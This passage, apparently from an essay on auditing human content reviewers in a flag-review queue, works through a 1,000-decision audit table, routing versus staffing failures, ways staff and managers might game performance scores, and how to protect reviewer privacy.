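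As a rough substitute for the hospitals' ten-day follow-up, an auditor can measure the share of a reviewer's closed cases in which the same user triggers another flag within 30 days and a specialist then confirms the danger. As with Cara, escalating more cases while also missing more suggests less skill. The measure excludes users who never return or who return under another name, but this gap should be about the same for everyone on the queue.

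This method also needs about 3,800 cases from each reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between escalation rates of 10% and 12%. Someone who decides 60 cases a day reaches that number in three months, but a chemist who decides three a week would need more than 20 years. The method also only compares reviewers with each other, so if the whole team is equally bad, every reviewer looks normal.

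### An audit of 1,000 decisions

Suppose an auditor selects 1,000 past decisions, including extra cases that the monitor scored highest, so that 100 turn out to be dangerous. A panel of specialists judges each case again, with no time limit and without seeing the original verdict. A separate member of the audit team determines which skill each case needed, whether the reviewer had passed a test in that skill by the time of the decision, and whether someone else who had passed it was available. That person isn't told which decisions were wrong, because knowing that a reviewer made a mistake makes it tempting to call her unqualified.

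| Who decided | Decisions | Dangerous cases | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A qualified reviewer | 820 | 70 | 7 | 30 |
| An unqualified one, although a qualified one was available | 110 | 18 | 9 | 10 |
| An unqualified one, because no qualified one was available | 70 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 22 | 49 |

The reviewers were right in 929 cases, or 93%, but they missed 22 of the 100 dangerous ones. Qualified reviewers missed 10% of the dangerous cases they reviewed, and unqualified reviewers missed half of theirs.

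Better routing would probably have prevented about seven of the nine misses in the second row, since qualified reviewers would have missed about two of those 18 cases as well. By the same reasoning, better staffing would have prevented about five of the six misses in the third row. The company should start with routing, because the people it needed were already at work.

These estimates are rough. With nine misses in 18 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 74%, so the audit can't establish whether routing or staffing matters more. It provides much stronger evidence that both routing and staffing failures lead to more misses than review by a qualified person. The misrouted cases may also have been harder, so better routing might help less than it appears to.

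Whether a case belongs in the second or third row depends on whether a qualified reviewer was available. The auditor should count someone as available only if they could have opened the case before its deadline. A chemist who is on duty with ten cases waiting may not be able to open an eleventh in time. If that was true for 40 of the 110 misrouted cases, those 40 belong in the third row, and the company has a staffing problem that could be mistaken for a software problem.

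The seven misses by qualified reviewers need a closer look, and the record of each decision can help explain them. It might show that three reviewers each closed a long conversation within a minute, after more than 100 other cases that shift, that two saw the flagged message but not the ones before it, and that the last two had the time and information but still misjudged the case. More training might help those last two, but it would do little for the other five.

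A sample of decisions leaves out cases that nobody decided. If chemistry flags sat unread because two teams each thought the other had them, they would not be among the 1,000. The auditor should separately count cases that expired, stayed open past their deadline or never had an owner. Cases where the reviewer was right but lacked the power to act also need their own count, because they appear as successes in the table.

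### Gaming and the privacy of staff

People game scores that affect their pay. Some airports reward or penalise officers according to how many planted images they catch. A reviewer scored this way can do well by escalating anything doubtful, so her score must also include the share of false alarms she closes. Colleagues can warn each other about planted cases they have just seen. If managers set a minimum time per case, reviewers can leave cases open while they do something else. Using each planted case only once per team, and having auditors treat review time as evidence without setting a target for it, would prevent some of this.

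Managers can cheat more effectively than reviewers can. They can write easy test cases, plant them on quiet mornings when everyone is fresh, or redefine competence. If the company in the audit had declared that a half-day course qualified every generalist to review chemistry cases, the second and third rows of the table would have been empty, but the same 22 dangerous cases would still have got through. Someone outside the team that runs the queue should therefore set the qualifying test and choose when to plant cases.

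A record detailed enough for an audit also reveals a lot about the employee. It can show that someone slows down after reading about child abuse, or makes more mistakes on night shifts, and an employer could infer a health problem from either. The saved screens also contain users' private conversations. Cigna gave its doctors monthly scorecards of the cases they had cleared. After reporters obtained the spreadsheet of totals, ProPublica published three doctors' names and numbers, including one doctor's 121,000 denials in two months. The totals couldn't show how much say those doctors had in how the company made them work.

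If a company removed names altogether, an auditor couldn't notice that one reviewer keeps making the same mistake. The company can instead store decisions under staff codes, let only the auditors match codes to people, and delete saved screens after a fixed period. Managers would ordinarily see team results, and would see an individual's score only when it rested on enough cases to be reliable. Based on the airport figures, that means more than 200 planted cases before a score affects anyone's job. Few specialist reviewers will ever reach that number, so their employers will have to rely on proficiency tests and blind second reviews by colleagues.
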